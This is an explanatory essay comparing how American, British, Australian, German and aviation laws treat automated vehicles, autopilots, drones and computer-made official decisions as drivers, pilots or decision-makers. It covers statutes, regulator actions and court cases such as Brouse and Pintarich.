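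Michigan's clause also does not rule out drivers other than the software. When Smith wrote, the state defined "operate" to include causing an automated vehicle to move in automatic mode. An engineer who started the car could therefore be an operator alongside the software, and Smith called the combined definitions "a mess".

### System, owner, manufacturer or provider

Texas has changed its rule on who counts as the driver. *S.B. No. 2205* (2017) made the owner of the driving system the operator, "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and vehicle laws, even if the owner was far from the car. Since September 2025, *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) has instead made the system itself the operator, "including for purposes of assessing compliance". Citations go to the vehicle's owner or to the company that holds a state authorisation to operate it.

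This separates two roles that the old clause combined, since the software now legally does the driving and a person receives the paperwork. But the change from "solely" to "including" could matter more. The old legal fiction was confined to one stated purpose, while the new one gives only an example of a purpose and states no limit, so judges may have to set one, as they did in *Walton*.

The state's guidance doesn't quite follow the statute. In a handout for police, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) describes the operator as "the entity or person who causes the Automated Driving System to engage". The handout may use this wording because an officer at the roadside can telephone an entity or a person.

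Another option is to make the vehicle's manufacturer its sole driver, as a Georgia bill, HB 248, did (Smith, 2017, *Georgia and Virginia legislation for automated driving and delivery robots*). Smith noted that the bill could instead have named the developer of the driving system. The difference matters when one company builds the car and another adds the driving software, because the carmaker may have little control over how the car behaves.

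The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), a model statute for American states on which Smith was the reporter, lets a company volunteer to be the "automated-driving provider" for particular vehicles instead of designating the company that seems best placed. To qualify, the company must have helped to develop a driving system, submitted a safety report to NHTSA, or registered with NHTSA as a manufacturer. It must also declare under penalty of perjury that it can do the job and that there is sufficient evidence its vehicles can obey the rules of the road. While the system drives, the provider is legally the vehicle's only driver, and the official comment accordingly describes such vehicles as driven "not by individuals or even computers but by companies".

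A company has no obvious reason to volunteer as a provider, so the act creates one. A state can't register an automated vehicle without a provider, and few people will buy a car they can't register. The weakness is that if the provider goes out of business, the state can suspend the registration, and the owner may be left with a car that is lawful only when a human drives it.

The act also covers a system that disengages just before a crash. Automated operation ends only when a human ends it, so the provider remains the driver if the system fails at speed. The comment suggests that if a passenger grabs the wheel to avoid a danger the system created, a court may treat automated operation as continuing until the danger has passed.

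Of these answers, the provider comes closest to what people usually want from a driver, which is somebody who can answer questions afterwards. But this answer does less to equate software with a human than the Michigan clause does, because it attributes the software's driving to a company and treats the company as the driver.

### Britain's blameless driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in a vehicle with an authorised self-driving feature engaged, and who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so. Section 49 treats this person as the driver "for the purposes of any enactment", but under section 47 they commit no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. The Act's sections on drivers were not in force when Parliament passed it, or in the official text of August 2024.

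The Act thus applies its legal fiction to the human, by treating the user as the driver. Under section 49, this does not mean that users caused anything the vehicle did by itself. They are responsible for what they actually do and for their own condition. A drunk user-in-charge can't rely on the immunity, because section 47 excludes "the condition or qualifications of the driver" from what counts as the way a vehicle is driven.

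The immunity has other limits. If the vehicle issues a demand for the user to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out, unless the vehicle then breaches certain requirements of its authorisation. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or where the vehicle is parked if the user chooses to leave it. Users lose it if they tamper with the equipment to engage the system where it isn't authorised. A defendant who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, which will probably require data from the vehicle.

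According to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that is responsible in the user's place for how the vehicle drives. A vehicle that can travel without a user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator to oversee it. The regulator can impose sanctions, including fines and compliance orders, and can suspend an operator's licence, according to Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

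Although the British scheme is more complicated than Michigan's single sentence, passengers can work out from it which duties are theirs. The commentary to the American uniform act calls this division of duties thoughtful, but favors giving the provider every duty of a driver under the rules of the road, so that nobody has to sort them. That is simpler for robotaxis, but in a privately owned car the person in the front seat may be the only one who can check that the children are wearing seat belts.

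### Duties beyond steering

Suppose a driverless taxi carrying one sleeping passenger turns across a cyclist's path at night, knocks her down and breaks her wrist. A human driver in the same crash could have broken several rules in addition to steering badly.

A human driver needs a licence. Texas's 2017 law "considered" the system licensed, and the New York bill would do the same, while the current Texas law and the uniform act drop the requirement. An ordinary licence shows that the driver has passed a test, and the state can take it away for bad driving, but a deemed licence serves neither purpose. States therefore have to provide substitutes, which vary in strength. Texas requires companies to obtain an authorisation before they carry passengers or goods without a human driver, but the application consists largely of statements by the company or manufacturer, and the department must approve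 it if the paperwork is in order. Stricter California rules, announced in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require a company to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, or ten times as many for heavy vehicles, and to submit a structured argument that its vehicles are safe.

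After the collision, a human driver would have to stop, give their details and help the cyclist. In Texas these duties fall on "the automated motor vehicle", on someone acting for it, or on any human driver. It is strange to give the car itself a legal duty when it can't be punished for breaking it. The software can stop and call a remote employee, who can give the company's details and send for an ambulance, but nobody is there to hold the cyclist's bicycle or keep her warm. The New York bill divides the duties more sensibly by requiring the car to remain at the scene and the owner, or someone acting for the owner, to report the crash. A British user-in-charge would probably have to give details personally, since they are the driver for everything except how the vehicle drives.

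A police officer may wave a driverless taxi to the kerb. Texas requires commercial operators to give the state a plan that explains how emergency workers can communicate with support staff, tell whether the automated system is engaged and remove the vehicle safely. California requires companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials there can also send companies an electronic order to keep out of an area, which they can't do with human drivers. A company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes of receiving the order. In Britain, the 2024 Act lets police stop, seize and detain automated vehicles, as CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes.

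### Tickets and California's notices of noncompliance

The officer may also want to write a ticket. Parking tickets cause little trouble because they can go to the vehicle's owner, no matter who parked it. San Francisco issued 8,309 of them to Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) puts the fines at $957,008, or about $115 each. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in November 2026 someone filmed a Waymo driving around the city with a parking ticket still on its windshield.

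Moving violations are harder to enforce against software because police traditionally ticket the driver. When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo in September 2025, they could only contact the company, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue manufacturers a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for such violations.

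The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains how an officer serves a notice of noncompliance on an empty car. The officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming, and then leaves it with the vehicle's registration and insurance papers. If a company representative comes to the scene, the officer can hand them the notice instead. The manufacturer must send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer reasonably believed the driving put others at risk and marked the notice for priority review. A manufacturer that fails to do so can lose its permit.

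Phil Ting, the legislator behind the rule, overstated its effect when he said that it would treat driverless cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel". A real person would usually have to pay a fine, whereas the bill set no specific punishment for a notice. According to The Washington Times (2026), the DMV instead investigates and determines what the company must fix, and it can restrict, suspend or revoke the operating permit if the company can't fix the problem.

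For a large fleet, a restriction on where its cars may drive is probably a stronger sanction than a fine. Waymo can pay $115 fines indefinitely, but on 11 November 2026 the DMV barred its cars from California's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said that earlier corrective measures had not kept the cars out of construction zones. Waymo said that the construction-site incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it temporarily restricted its freeway service in other markets too. If a human driver had ignored the officers on Highway 280, the state could have punished only that driver, whereas it could restrict every car that ran the same Waymo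 software.

### Who pays, and how well the software must drive

The cyclist with the broken wrist probably cares more about her medical bills than about traffic tickets. Under Michigan's general clause, the system is the driver for deciding whether it broke the traffic laws. But the system has no money, and the clause doesn't name anyone who must pay in its place. The legislature did name someone in a companion section on fleets that vehicle manufacturers run in areas they choose. That section has almost the same driver clause, followed by two more sentences. They require the manufacturer to insure the vehicles and to "assume liability" whenever the system is at fault in an incident, subject to the state's insurance law. The second sentence would have been unnecessary if the driver clause had already settled who pays.

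Texas legislators seem to have noticed the same gap. Another bill, introduced in the Texas Legislature in 2025, proposed to treat the manufacturer of the driving system as the operator solely to determine liability after a collision. *S.B. No. 2807* contains no such rule. It requires liability insurance, but insurance normally pays only once somebody is liable. A company sued by the cyclist might point to the clause and argue that the software, not the company, was the operator. The better argument is that the legislature did not create the fiction to leave injured people with no one to sue, although the word "including" makes that argument harder to make than it would have been in 2017.

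The New York bill makes the owner liable for traffic violations, which includes the fine but not necessarily compensation for the cyclist's injured wrist. The uniform act makes the provider responsible for violations and preserves remedies under other law. The cyclist would therefore have to rely on negligence or product liability.

The driver clauses can help her with part of that claim. As Vellinga notes, breaking a traffic rule can lead to liability, and these clauses confirm that the rules apply when software is driving. If the taxi failed to give way, she can point to a violation. But a driver can obey every rule and still be careless, for instance by passing a wobbling cyclist at a lawful speed. Texas requires that an automated vehicle be "capable of operating in compliance" with traffic laws, and the uniform act requires the provider to take "reasonable steps" to comply with them.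 Neither test determines whether the taxi should have noticed the wobble and slowed down. Britain's benchmark of the careful and competent human driver comes closer, but a court or regulator still has to work out what such a driver would have seen.

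## Autopilots in place of pilots

The driving clauses mostly replace the only human at the controls. Aviation has an older and more cautious arrangement, in which a machine replaces one crew member while another stays in charge. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a second in command, or co-pilot, on charter and small commuter aircraft that carry passengers under instrument flight rules, the rules for flying in cloud, when pilots can't rely on looking outside. Since 1978, section 135.105 of the federal aviation regulations has let companies use an autopilot instead. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still listed the section in July 2026.

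Suppose a charter company wants to fly six passengers through cloud in a twin-engine turboprop with eight passenger seats, and would rather not pay for a co-pilot.

### What the autopilot has to do

Under FAA rules, an autopilot can't replace a pilot whom the aircraft's flight manual requires. A co-pilot is also required, whatever the equipment, on any aircraft with ten or more passenger seats and on any flight that makes a Category II approach, which is a landing approach in very poor visibility. The company's turboprop has fewer than ten passenger seats, and its manual allows one pilot, so the company can apply.

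The autopilot must be FAA-approved, in working order and able to "maintain flight and maneuver it about the three axes" (pitch, roll and yaw). The company must also satisfy the agency that it can operate safely and within the rules this way. If it does, the FAA amends the company's operations specifications, which list what that company may do, and adds any limits it thinks necessary. Another company with an identical aircraft and autopilot must satisfy the FAA separately.

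On commuter flights, which are scheduled services in small aircraft, a pilot flying with an autopilot in place of a second pilot needs at least 100 hours in command of that make and model. Section 135.105 sets no such minimum for charter flights, though other rules cover pilots' general experience.

Only the three-axis condition describes what the autopilot must do, and it covers a fraction of a co-pilot's job. A co-pilot also talks to air traffic control, reads out checklists, notices that the captain has set the wrong altitude, and lands the aircraft if the captain collapses. The FAA can ask about these tasks when a company applies, but the regulation doesn't list them. The rules are much stricter for humans. In a letter to an Ohio operator, the FAA (2015) said that anyone in the second seat who has duties must hold a pilot's certificate and have the right training, and that the company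 must observe the limits on working hours.

The best defence of the three-axis test is that an autopilot frees the remaining pilot to do the other tasks. The FAA used similar reasoning when it allowed autopilots at lower altitudes after take-off. Its *Revision to Minimum Altitudes for the Use of an Autopilot* (1997) explains that pilots who spend less time on the controls can scan for other aircraft and respond sooner to malfunctions. The defence holds for the radio and the checklists, and to some extent for catching mistakes, although people are not very good at catching their own. It fails if the only pilot collapses, because the passengers then have no pilot to do those tasks.

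### Does an autopilot count as a second pilot?

Another FAA rule requires a cockpit voice recorder in turbine aircraft that have more than one engine and six or more passenger seats, and "for which two pilots are required by certification or operating rules". Whether the charter company must install one depends on how section 135.105 affects the two-pilot rule. If the autopilot satisfies that rule, the flight still requires two pilots, so the company must install a recorder. If section 135.105 lifts the rule, the flight requires only one pilot and the company doesn't need a recorder. The warehouse ordinance raised the same question about the watchman's duty to report blocked hydrants.

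The FAA has given both answers. Mayo Aviation, a Colorado company, asked in 2013 about a Beech 200 much like the one in the example. The FAA (2014) replied that the aircraft needed a voice recorder. The operating rule still required two pilots. Section 135.105 let the company substitute an autopilot for one of them, but it didn't mention the recorder rule and so could not cancel it. The agency's lawyers also pointed to the recorder's purpose. These aircraft don't have to carry flight data recorders, so the voice recorder may be the only recording investigators have after a crash.

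The letter almost immediately led the FAA's Boston office to order a Philadelphia operator to stop flying its King Air under instrument rules. The office then withdrew the order (AINonline, 2014).

In April 2015 the agency changed its position in a letter to a business aviation association (FAA, 2015). It decided that it was "reasonable" to read section 135.105 as relief from the two-pilot rule, so a company that uses a working autopilot under that section needs no recorder. The agency had learned that many companies had no co-pilot programme and relied entirely on autopilots. Its field staff had often accepted these companies' aircraft without recorders and had given inconsistent advice.

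The second reading fits the text at least as well, since the heading of section 135.105 uses the word "exception". But it fits the recorder's purpose worse, because even if a lone pilot says little, a recorder would still pick up radio calls, alarms and engine sounds. The FAA found no sign that anyone had considered how the rules would interact when it adopted the recorder requirement in 1988. It chose the reading that avoided grounding people who had relied for years on the other reading not being applied. That is a respectable reason, but it has little to do with what an autopilot can replace.

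The relief is narrow. It doesn't override a two-pilot requirement in an aircraft's type certificate, the document that approves the design. It also ends when the autopilot fails. Operators may fly for a limited time with certain other equipment broken, but they can't fly on instruments with one pilot and a failed autopilot. The charter company would have to fly only in visual conditions or find a co-pilot. To use the co-pilot, it would need an approved training programme and a voice recorder. Without both, an aircraft that was legal to fly with one pilot and an autopilot becomes illegal to fly with a qualified co-pilot instead. The FAA confirmed to the Ohio operator that the recorder rule also applies when a company chooses to switch off the autopilot and fly with two pilots.

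The type certificate for the Cessna 525, a small jet, allows a similar substitution by requiring either two pilots or one pilot and a specified autopilot. The FAA's lawyers concluded in 2012 that the jet needed a recorder, because they did not want the less demanding option to determine whether a sophisticated aircraft had to carry one. The 2015 letter describes that conclusion without expressly withdrawing it.

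### The duties that stay with the pilot

Section 135.105 does not reduce the duties of the pilot who remains. Under section 91.3 of the federal regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as necessary. Section 91.113 requires "each person operating an aircraft" to watch for and avoid other aircraft whenever the weather permits. This applies even under instrument flight rules, so the charter pilot must keep watch as soon as the aircraft leaves the cloud.

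Courts had already reached a similar position when autopilots were fairly crude. On the morning of 18 July 1947, an army Black Widow fighter was flying over Wauseon, Ohio, at 220 miles an hour under what the court called "robot control". It struck a light aircraft, an Aeronca Cub, and killed the pilot, Walter Hyde, 23, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle, 18. The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction at 15-second intervals and never saw the other aircraft. He didn't know he had hit it until he returned to base.

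In *Brouse v. United States*, Judge Freed (1949) held that the army fighter's failure to keep a proper lookout was negligent. He said that those in charge of an aircraft under robot control have an "unavoidable" duty to keep a constant lookout, and that this duty is particularly clear on an established airway. He did not discuss whether a glance every 15 seconds would have been enough, but the fighter covered nearly a mile in that time. The United States had to pay the two families a total of $19,882.50, including $2,800 for the Cub.

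*Brouse* is an easy case in one respect, because nobody could argue that the fighter's autopilot had been keeping the lookout. It could hold a course but couldn't detect other aircraft. Under the judgment, operators remain responsible for the lookout when an autopilot is flying, but it leaves open what should happen once a machine can both fly and keep a lookout.

### Replacing the pilot's eyes

"See and avoid" refers to a human sense, sight, as well as a result, avoiding other aircraft. The electronic version, "detect and avoid", has the same result but replaces human sight with sensors such as radar, cameras or radio receivers. Once these find another aircraft, either the software or a person on the ground steers clear of it.

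Human sight is a modest benchmark for detecting other aircraft. An aircraft on a steady collision course stays at the same point in the windscreen as it grows larger, so a pilot can easily miss it. A radio receiver can detect aircraft in cloud, in darkness or behind the tail, but only if they are transmitting, so it will miss a glider without a transmitter that an alert pilot would spot on a clear day. Because the two methods tend to miss different aircraft, a regulator can't compare them just by counting how many each one finds.

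Drones have nobody on board to look out. Under Part 107 of the federal regulations, someone on the ground must normally keep a small drone in sight, and a company that wants to fly further needs a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, it would cover deliveries, farming, surveying and similar work at or below 400 feet, with drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds including their load.

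The proposal doesn't say that a sensor "sees" or that software is a pilot. The FAA instead took the longer route of writing new rules, and it changed other people's duties in the process. Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, equipment that continuously broadcasts their position. A drone would have to give way to any aircraft that broadcasts this way or through an approved alternative device. As the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains, the drone would otherwise have a presumptive right of way, except:

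- in the controlled airspace around busier airports, known as Class B and Class C;
- over the most densely populated areas;
- when the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.

Drones would have to be able to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in that controlled airspace and over those crowded areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of an old aeroplane with no transmitter would have to see the drone and get out of its way. If a Part 108 drone had been flying low over Ohio farmland in the fighter's place, Walter Hyde would have had to give way.

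This allocation is strange because a delivery drone is much smaller than an aeroplane, so the proposal relies on human sight where it is least likely to work. The FAA received about 3,100 comments, more than half of which discussed right of way, and many commenters doubted that crewed aircraft could yield in practice. Some wanted every crewed aircraft at low altitude to carry a transmitter. A smaller group thought drones should bear more of the burden and detect all other aircraft. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but was worried about the expense.

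Under the proposal, a pilot could also lose the right of way without knowing it, because the protection depends on broadcasting and a transmitter can fail silently. When the agency reopened comments for two weeks in January 2026, it asked whether the alternative devices could warn their users of a fault. A warning light would help, but the pilot would still have to look for the drone, which is very hard to see.

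### Who is in charge of a drone nobody flies

Part 108 would also divide the pilot's authority. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training and compliance with the rules. A flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate.

AirData, a company that sells drone software, describes the supervisor as the "final authority" on the safe operation of all the operator's drones. Section 91.3 gives the same title to the pilot in command, who has that authority over one aircraft and is usually aboard it. A supervisor could have it over dozens of drones flying at once, without watching any of them. That may be sensible if most of the important decisions are made before take-off, when someone chooses the software, the route and the maintenance schedule, but it is less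 reassuring when a drone is heading for a helicopter.

The flight coordinator is supposed to handle that situation but would have limited means of doing so. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system, and that industry groups objected to the loss of direct control. A coordinator might tell a drone to land or turn back, but couldn't take the controls as the pilot in *Brouse* could have. Even if the automated system malfunctioned, the coordinator's commands would have to pass through it. But someone who watches several highly automated drones and rarely flies by hand might make things worse by taking direct control.

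The operator DroneUp opposes removing the remote pilot and considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous substitute. Duquette's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* objects more specifically that the proposal expects supervisors and coordinators to be "familiar" with airspace and flight restrictions but sets no standard for proving it. Duquette, a former airline-style dispatcher, points out that aircraft dispatchers also control flights from the ground and must pass written and practical tests. This objection seems fair, since the FAA could drop the requirement to know how to fly and still test whether people know when to intervene.

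The final rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, where it had been since July. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) gives the statutory deadline as 7 December and notes that Congress's audit office found gaps in the FAA's planning to prevent collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. The right-of-way rules may well change before they take effect.

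### If the only pilot collapses

The more immediate risk to the charter company's passengers is that their pilot has a heart attack. A co-pilot would land the aircraft, but an ordinary autopilot may keep it level until the fuel runs out.

In 2020 the FAA approved the first aircraft with Garmin's Autoland, a system that can land the plane if the pilot no longer can. A passenger presses a button, or the system activates itself if the pilot seems unresponsive. It then chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, flies the approach, lands and stops the engines. Passengers would probably miss this more than anything else a co-pilot might do, but under section 135.105 an autopilot that meets the three-axis test qualifies whether or not it can land.

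Autoland also does not become the pilot in law. On a charter flight, the pilot the company designated remains in command "at all times during that flight", and the FAA's rule makes no exception for an unconscious pilot. That pilot is therefore still legally in command while Autoland, which has no legal authority, lands the aircraft. This does little harm, because nobody is likely to prosecute a passenger for pressing the button. A functional equivalence clause would matter much more if a company planned to rely on Autoland, for instance by assigning a pilot whose health did not meet the usual standard.

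Autoland was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots on board lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system activated itself and reported to air traffic control that the pilot was incapacitated. But according to the operator, both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and they decided to leave the system in control until it landed near Denver. Their responsibility under section 91.3 made sense throughout because, although the system did all the flying, they could judge whether to let it.

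European regulators have examined a similar substitution for airlines. Manufacturers had proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other rested, and some hoped eventually to have a single pilot for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study, and in 2025 the researchers concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could adequately show that even the first arrangement was as safe as having two pilots at work. The pilot at the controls might fall asleep or become ill with no one there to notice, and toilet breaks were also a problem. Mistakes could go uncorrected for longer, and a colleague who had just woken up might be too groggy to help.

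An airliner with a second pilot asleep a few steps from the cockpit still has a human backup, while the charter company's turboprop has none. This difference is partly because an airliner carries many more people, but the regulators also set different tests. Section 135.105 requires a company to show that it can operate "safely" with an autopilot, while the European researchers asked whether one working pilot would be as safe as two. The charter company might well pass the first test and fail the second.

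## Official decisions made by computer

A legislature that gives a decision to an official usually expects the official to think before deciding. Anyone can check afterwards whether an autopilot held its course, but a letter refusing a pension looks the same whether or not somebody considered the claim. A statute can easily provide that a computer's refusal counts as an official's refusal, but it is less clear whether a statute can also make up for the lack of human judgement.

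### Section 6A

Australia has more experience with official decisions made by computer than most countries. Under section 6A of its *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999*, the Secretary, who heads the department responsible for benefits, may arrange for computer programs to make decisions under social security law. The programs must be under the Secretary's control, and their decisions are "taken to be" the Secretary's. Australian drafters use that phrase much as others use "deemed". The Attorney-General's Department reports in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) that Parliament added the section in 2001, and it counts 46 instances of federal legislation that authorise automated decisions.

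Section 6A has hardly any conditions compared with the warehouse ordinance. It doesn't require anyone to test the program or tell claimants about it. Some other Australian clauses include more safeguards. One, published by the free legal database AustLII, lets the head of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, replace a computer's action if satisfied that it was wrong.

Section 6A also doesn't distinguish between calculations and decisions that need judgement. A cleaner's part-rate unemployment payment, for example, depends on what she earns each fortnight. Anyone who applies the formula correctly gets the same figure, so working it out takes very little judgement. Waiving a debt takes more, because Australian law lets the Secretary do so if satisfied, among other things, that there are "special circumstances". If the department overpays the cleaner by A$900 while she is in hospital,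 and a program refuses to waive the debt because its form has no box for what happened to her, section 6A treats the refusal as the Secretary's.

Section 6A can make a computer's refusal the Secretary's decision, but it probably doesn't establish that the Secretary considered the applicant's reasons. Under the British approach in *Fowler*, a court accepts the inevitable consequences of a legal fiction within the fiction's purposes. If a program grants a waiver, a court must presumably treat the Secretary as satisfied, because otherwise no computer could validly grant one. But the court doesn't have to pretend that someone weighed facts that no person or program looked at. The Attorney-General's Department says that administrative law applies whether a human or a computer decides. A court could therefore accept a refusal as the Secretary's decision and still set it aside because the program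 ignored something relevant.

### The letter Pintarich took to the bank

Joseph Pintarich filed several years of Australian tax returns late, and by November 2014 he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

Celantano and Pintarich discussed the debt by telephone in early December and understood what they had agreed differently. Celantano wrote in a note that the office required the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing so that he could take it to the bank.

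Celantano typed some details into one of the office's hundreds of computer templates. The program produced a letter, which went out on 8 December under a deputy commissioner's name. Celantano hadn't read it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. The sum was about A$318,000 less than the debt. Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him money, and he paid on the last day.

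In February the office told his accountant that it was still considering the interest. It refused the request in May 2015, said in August that it had sent the December letter in error, and in May 2016 waived part of the interest. Pintarich asked the Federal Court to set aside the 2016 decision. He argued that the office had already used its power in December 2014 to waive the interest and couldn't use it again. He lost and appealed.

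In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges thought that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt, but Justices Moshinsky and Derrington ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich time to pay, but had reached no conclusion about the interest and wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much.

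The majority took this test from a refugee case, *Semunigus*, in which a tribunal member had signed a decision and handed it to the staff shortly before new submissions arrived. The question was whether the decision had become final. Nobody doubted that the member had thought about it, so the judges in that case had no reason to consider what would happen if an official letter was issued without any such thought.

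Moshinsky and Derrington accepted that their result might seem unfair, and that people might be less able to rely on official letters. But they thought such mistakes were unlikely to happen very often. To disown a letter, an agency would also usually need evidence that the letter didn't reflect a real conclusion.

Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that a decision usually involves a mental process, but thought this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano had authority over the request, was doing his job and meant to send a letter. If he had dictated it, received a faulty version from a typist and signed it unread, it would still have been a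 decision. Kerr saw no difference when the typist was a computer. (His test has limits. A tax demand from a dog catcher would not count.)

Kerr's approach seems better suited to an office that sends letters in bulk, because a taxpayer can't inspect an officer's mind to find out which letters are decisions. Kerr pointed out that the tax office could still have argued that the letter was an invalid decision, which an agency may in some circumstances treat as void and make again, but the office chose not to. Kerr's remarks about algorithms, however, go further than the case required. The program only filled in a template and didn't assess anyone's request. The mistake was that a human officer sent a letter without reading it.

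The appeal judges had asked Pintarich's lawyers whether he wanted to argue contract or estoppel, which can stop people from going back on statements that others have relied on. When he tried to, all three judges refused to let him because he hadn't raised the arguments at trial. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court declined to hear a further appeal that October. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called this a missed opportunity and doubted that such mistakes would stay rare, since at least 29 federal provisions already let computers make decisions.

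### What a deeming clause would have changed

Kerr mentioned a business names statute that treats a computer's decision as the agency's. No such clause covered Pintarich's letter, because nothing like section 6A applied to the power to waive interest.

The clause would have removed the majority's objection to decisions made entirely by computer. If every decision required a human mental process, a program could never make one, and the clause would have nothing to apply to. In the Ratnagiri cinema case, the Supreme Court of India rejected a reading that would have left a deeming provision with no effect, and an Australian court would probably reject this one too.

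Pintarich might still have lost, because section 6A treats a program's decision as the Commissioner's but doesn't turn a drafting error into a decision. The tax office had left the decision about interest to Celantano and used the program only to produce the letter. The program had not compared Pintarich's circumstances with the legal grounds for a waiver or applied any rule about waivers.

Broader wording might not have helped Pintarich either. A clause in the *National Health Act 1953* covers computer programs used for any "administrative action", which arguably includes sending a letter, but the tax office already accepted that it had sent his. He needed a provision that a computer-generated notice takes effect as the decision it appears to record. A legislature could write that in one sentence, and agencies would then be bound by their mistakes. But if the same clause let the agency substitute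 a correct decision at any time, as the Medicare clause does, it would give little protection to someone who had already borrowed money because of the notice.

A deeming clause matters more when a program rejects a claim overnight and no official sees it. Under the majority's test alone, a department might argue that it had made no decision, so the claimant had nothing to challenge. Section 6A treats the rejection as the Secretary's decision, so she can challenge it. The article *Deliberation and automation* proposes that courts solve this problem without a deeming clause by giving the word "decision" in Australia's judicial review statute a flexible, modern meaning.

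### Britain, Germany and the United States

Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998, headed *Use of computers*, allows decisions that fall to the Secretary of State to be made by an authorised officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". It explicitly makes the computer the decision-maker, without a legal fiction, so a court could hardly require a mental process. The officer is responsible for running the computer, which is a narrower duty than being responsible for each result. In some cases, a contractor can run it instead. Like section 6A, the British section makes no exception for decisions that need judgement.

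Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if legislation permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of judgement". An authority has discretion when the legal conditions are met and it may still choose what to do, such as whether to order the demolition of an illegally built garage. It has a margin of judgement when courts leave it some freedom to assess whether a condition is met, as they do with exam marks. A computer can therefore be allowed to charge a fixed fee, but not to mark an exam. Because the section excludes decisions that require judgement, the legislature didn't need to treat a machine as having exercised judgement.

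The German test depends on how much freedom the authority has, and a question can be hard even when the authority has none. For example, whether two people live together as a couple has, in legal theory, one right answer, which a court can check in full. The authority therefore has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement, but a program could easily get the answer wrong. The section also doesn't cover tax and social security, which have their own codes. Those codes allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, so this looser rule would apply to the cleaner's waiver.

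American tax law exempts automatically calculated penalties from supervisor approval instead of treating the computer as a supervisor. Under 26 USC 6751(b), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can't impose a tax penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who first determined it approves it in writing. This requirement doesn't apply to certain listed penalties or to any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

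Congress introduced the rule that a supervisor must approve tax penalties in 1998, because it was worried that IRS staff were threatening penalties to push taxpayers into settling. Exempting penalties calculated by computer makes sense given that purpose, since a program doesn't use penalties as a bargaining tactic. But a program also can't judge whether a taxpayer had a good excuse. In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the US Tax Court applied the exemption to a penalty for a substantial understatement of tax, which an IRS program had calculated without human review. If an examiner had determined the same penalty, a supervisor would have had to approve it, so the IRS can avoid supervisor approval by leaving out the examiner.

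### What Australian drafters ask for

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel drafts federal bills and advises departments on automation clauses. Its current guidance, the *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (5 March 2026), says that a computer needs express legislative authority to make a decision under legislation. The clause must also nominate, by position or title, a natural person who has ultimate responsibility. Drafters typically do this by providing that the computer's decision is taken to be that person's.

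The requirement of a responsible human does not ensure that a human judges the claim. The nominee is usually a minister or the head of an agency, who will never see the cleaner's file. The guidance also allows the nominee to be "the entity itself" if the agency is a separate legal person, though an agency is not a natural person on any ordinary reading. Having a nominee does give the claimant someone to sue and Parliament someone to question.

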